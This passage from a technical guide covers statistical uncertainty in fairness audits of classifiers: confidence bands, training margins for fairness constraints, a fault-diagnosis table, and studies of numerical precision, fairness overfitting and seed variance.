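Each interval in the table applies to a threshold chosen in advance. Someone who searches all the thresholds for the worst gap will find a large one by chance more than 5% of the time.

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a band for a whole CDF. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the true CDF is within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

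of the empirical CDF at every threshold, where $m$ is the number of people. The inequality assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. At 95%, the band extends 0.096 on each side for 200 people, 0.136 for 100 and 0.014 for 10,000. A developer can shade it around each curve in the plot.

To bound the gap at every threshold, both bands must hold at once. Raising each band's confidence level to 97.5% widens them to ±0.105 and ±0.148, so with at least 95% confidence, every true gap is within about 0.25 of the measured one. That is about twice as wide as the interval for a single threshold. The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which only tests whether the groups differ at any threshold, can detect a difference from a smaller gap. For these group sizes, its cut-off for the largest measured gap is about 0.17.

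The gap of 0.15 at a threshold of 0.4 falls between the two standards. It would be decent evidence of a real difference if the lender had already settled on 0.4, but not if the developer found the gap by looking for the worst threshold.

Chance inflates the Wasserstein-1 distance in test data, as it does in mini-batches. If two groups of 200 and 100 people have scores drawn from the same uniform distribution, the measured distance between them still averages about 0.04. To allow for this, a developer can shuffle the group labels among the 300 people many times and count how often the distance is at least as large as the original.

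### Leaving a margin during training

An untightened limit holds in the population only about half the time, because training for accuracy usually pushes a model right up to it. Xue and colleagues therefore tighten the limit by a multiple of the standard error:

$$\text{training gap}+z_\alpha\times\text{standard error}\;\le\;\text{limit}.$$

The developer chooses the probability of compliance, and that determines $z_\alpha$. It is 0.67 for 75% and 1.64 for 95%.

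With training groups of 10,000 and 5,000 and approval rates near 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 0.0087. For a 95% chance of meeting a limit of 0.05, the training gap must be at most 0.036, which leaves a margin of 0.014. With groups of 200 and 100, the margin would have to be 0.10, twice the limit. Only models that approve fewer than about 7% of both groups, or more than about 93%, could then comply, because their approval rates have very little sampling variance. On small data, requiring near-certain compliance therefore pushes training towards a constant prediction.

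Adding the margin directly requires estimating the variance and generally makes a convex constraint non-convex. Xue and colleagues instead require the limit to hold under every reweighting of the training data that stays within a set distance of equal weights. In large samples, the worst such reweighting adds almost exactly the same margin. For metrics built from counts, they update the model with a surrogate and the multiplier with the hard metric, as in the proxy-Lagrangian.

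The method was tested on the Adult data set with logistic regression, limiting the gap between men and women to values from 0.01 to 0.05. The full data set served as the population, and 100 training samples were drawn from it. Without a margin, the model met the limit in about half the runs. Adding a margin brought the share of compliant runs to the chosen probability, which ranged from 60% to 95%. Going from no margin to 95% raised the error rate by about 2%. A competing method, which updates the model on one half of the training data and the multipliers on the other, improved compliance only slightly.

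The chance of meeting every constraint falls as constraints are added. If each has an independent 95% chance of holding, two will both hold about 90% of the time, and ten will all hold only about 60% of the time. The theory also assumes a large sample and a single best model, and neural networks usually don't have a single best model. It covers new applicants only if they come from the same population as the training data, so a calibrated model still needs the audit.

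### Faults by symptom

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty never moves | Its gradient is zero or missing | Ask the library for the gradient of the penalty alone |
| The relaxed gap falls but the hard gap stays | The surrogate is too soft, or a few extreme scores dominate it | Recompute the relaxed gap on the saved scores with a higher sharpness, then without the most extreme 1% |
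| The hard gap is small at one threshold only | The penalty covers only that threshold | Plot the gap over the plausible range |
| Scores crowd near the threshold | Training has lowered the relaxed gap by shrinking the margins | Move the threshold by 0.01 each way and count the decisions that change |
| Results are good in training but poor on new data | Overfitting, sampling error or a different population | Compare the intervals on both data sets, then retrain with more data |
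| Results vary by seed | Training is sensitive to the order of the data or the starting weights | Train with at least five seeds and test them all on the same people |

The second symptom is a large surrogate-fairness gap. The error bound for a sharp surrogate limits this gap only on the data used to compute the gap, so a close match between the surrogate and the hard metric in training doesn't show how large the sampling error is.

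### Scores close to the threshold

Crowding near the threshold hides the hard gap and also makes decisions fragile. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept models, records and thresholds fixed and changed how the computer did the arithmetic. A decision can flip only if the numerical error is at least as large as the score's distance from the threshold, so the number of flips depends on how many people score very close to the threshold.

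Most of the changes were tiny. When one language model was used as a classifier in strict 32-bit arithmetic, its 204,204 decisions all matched the 64-bit reference on each of three different graphics processors. A faster setting that rounds numbers before multiplying them flipped about 40 decisions on each of two processors. Only a little over half of the flips on one processor also occurred on the other.

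Converting a larger language model to 8-bit numbers had a much bigger effect. It raised the share of people selected from 45% to 54% and reduced the gap between men and women from 0.0567 to 0.0417, so the model went from failing to passing at a tolerance of 0.05. When Zhang and Chu had both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version failed too. At the original thresholds, every pass or fail that changed had a sampling interval that already contained the limit, so the number format changed only results that were too close to call.

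### Results that don't carry over to new data

In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on small samples of COMPAS, with ordinary training and with three fairness penalties. All four methods had larger fairness gaps on new data than on the training data, especially with smaller samples. With some penalties, the difference was twice as large as with ordinary training. Part of the difference is probably noise, because a penalty can push the training gap nearly to zero, while even a fair model will have an absolute gap above zero on a small new sample.

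They recommend filling half of each batch from each group. With 2,500 training records and gender as the protected attribute, this reduced the test gap from 0.026 to 0.003 for a penalty on the gap itself and from 0.098 to 0.008 for HSIC, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for a third penalty. The change is easy and worth trying, though it may not work by reducing overfitting. A gap caused by overfitting should shrink as data are added, but without balanced batches the HSIC gap was 0.101 with 250 records and 0.098 with 2,500. Balancing may instead make the penalty more effective, for instance by reducing mini-batch bias. The formula for their metric averages model outputs between 0 and 1, so the results may not carry over to hard decisions.

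Corrections made after training can fail on new data too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) covers eight evaluations in different fields. Correction narrowed the fairness gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and field where the gap started above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and gaps that small are often within sampling error. Fitting the thresholds on held-out data or leaving out very small groups reversed each of the five failures among the large gaps.

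### Results that vary by seed

Two training runs with the same data and settings can differ in the order of the data and, usually, in their starting weights. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recogniser with six seeds and no fairness penalty. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, the error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points between runs, which is 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval for a single run. On held-out recordings of the kind used in training, the same six models differed by only 0.04 points, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed this variation.

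In a balanced comparison, the random seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the ethnicity gap, while the design choice under study, how much the model compresses audio, accounted for 8%. Compression mattered more for the age and gender gaps. The seed effect mostly faded when the training data was more varied and about twice as large, but training for longer on the same data did not reduce it.

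Fairness penalties on tabular data can be unstable too. On the bank data, the tuned sigmoid's gap averaged 0.014, with a standard deviation of 0.031. An absolute gap can't be negative, so a spread that large means a few runs had much bigger gaps than the average. By contrast, *Fairness Theatre* (2026) used 20 seeds to test a correction applied after training, and got almost identical group rates every time. The correction changed 706 predictions for residency in every run but none for gender, so the gender result doesn't show whether the correction is stable.

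A developer can separate unstable training from sampling error by using the two-experiment design from *From Fragile to Certified* (2025). The first experiment fits a new classifier to each of many 1,000-person samples, and the second repeatedly tests a single classifier on fresh samples of the same size. If the fairness gap varies much more in the first experiment, training is adding instability beyond the sampling error.

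Testing the models from all the seeds on the same people makes the comparison far more precise, because only people who get different decisions from two models affect the difference between those models' gaps. If two models disagree about 3% of the 300 people in the example, that difference has a standard error of about 0.02, compared with about 0.09 if each model were tested on different people. The spread across seeds describes the training method, but the lender will use only one model, and that model has to pass on its own test results.
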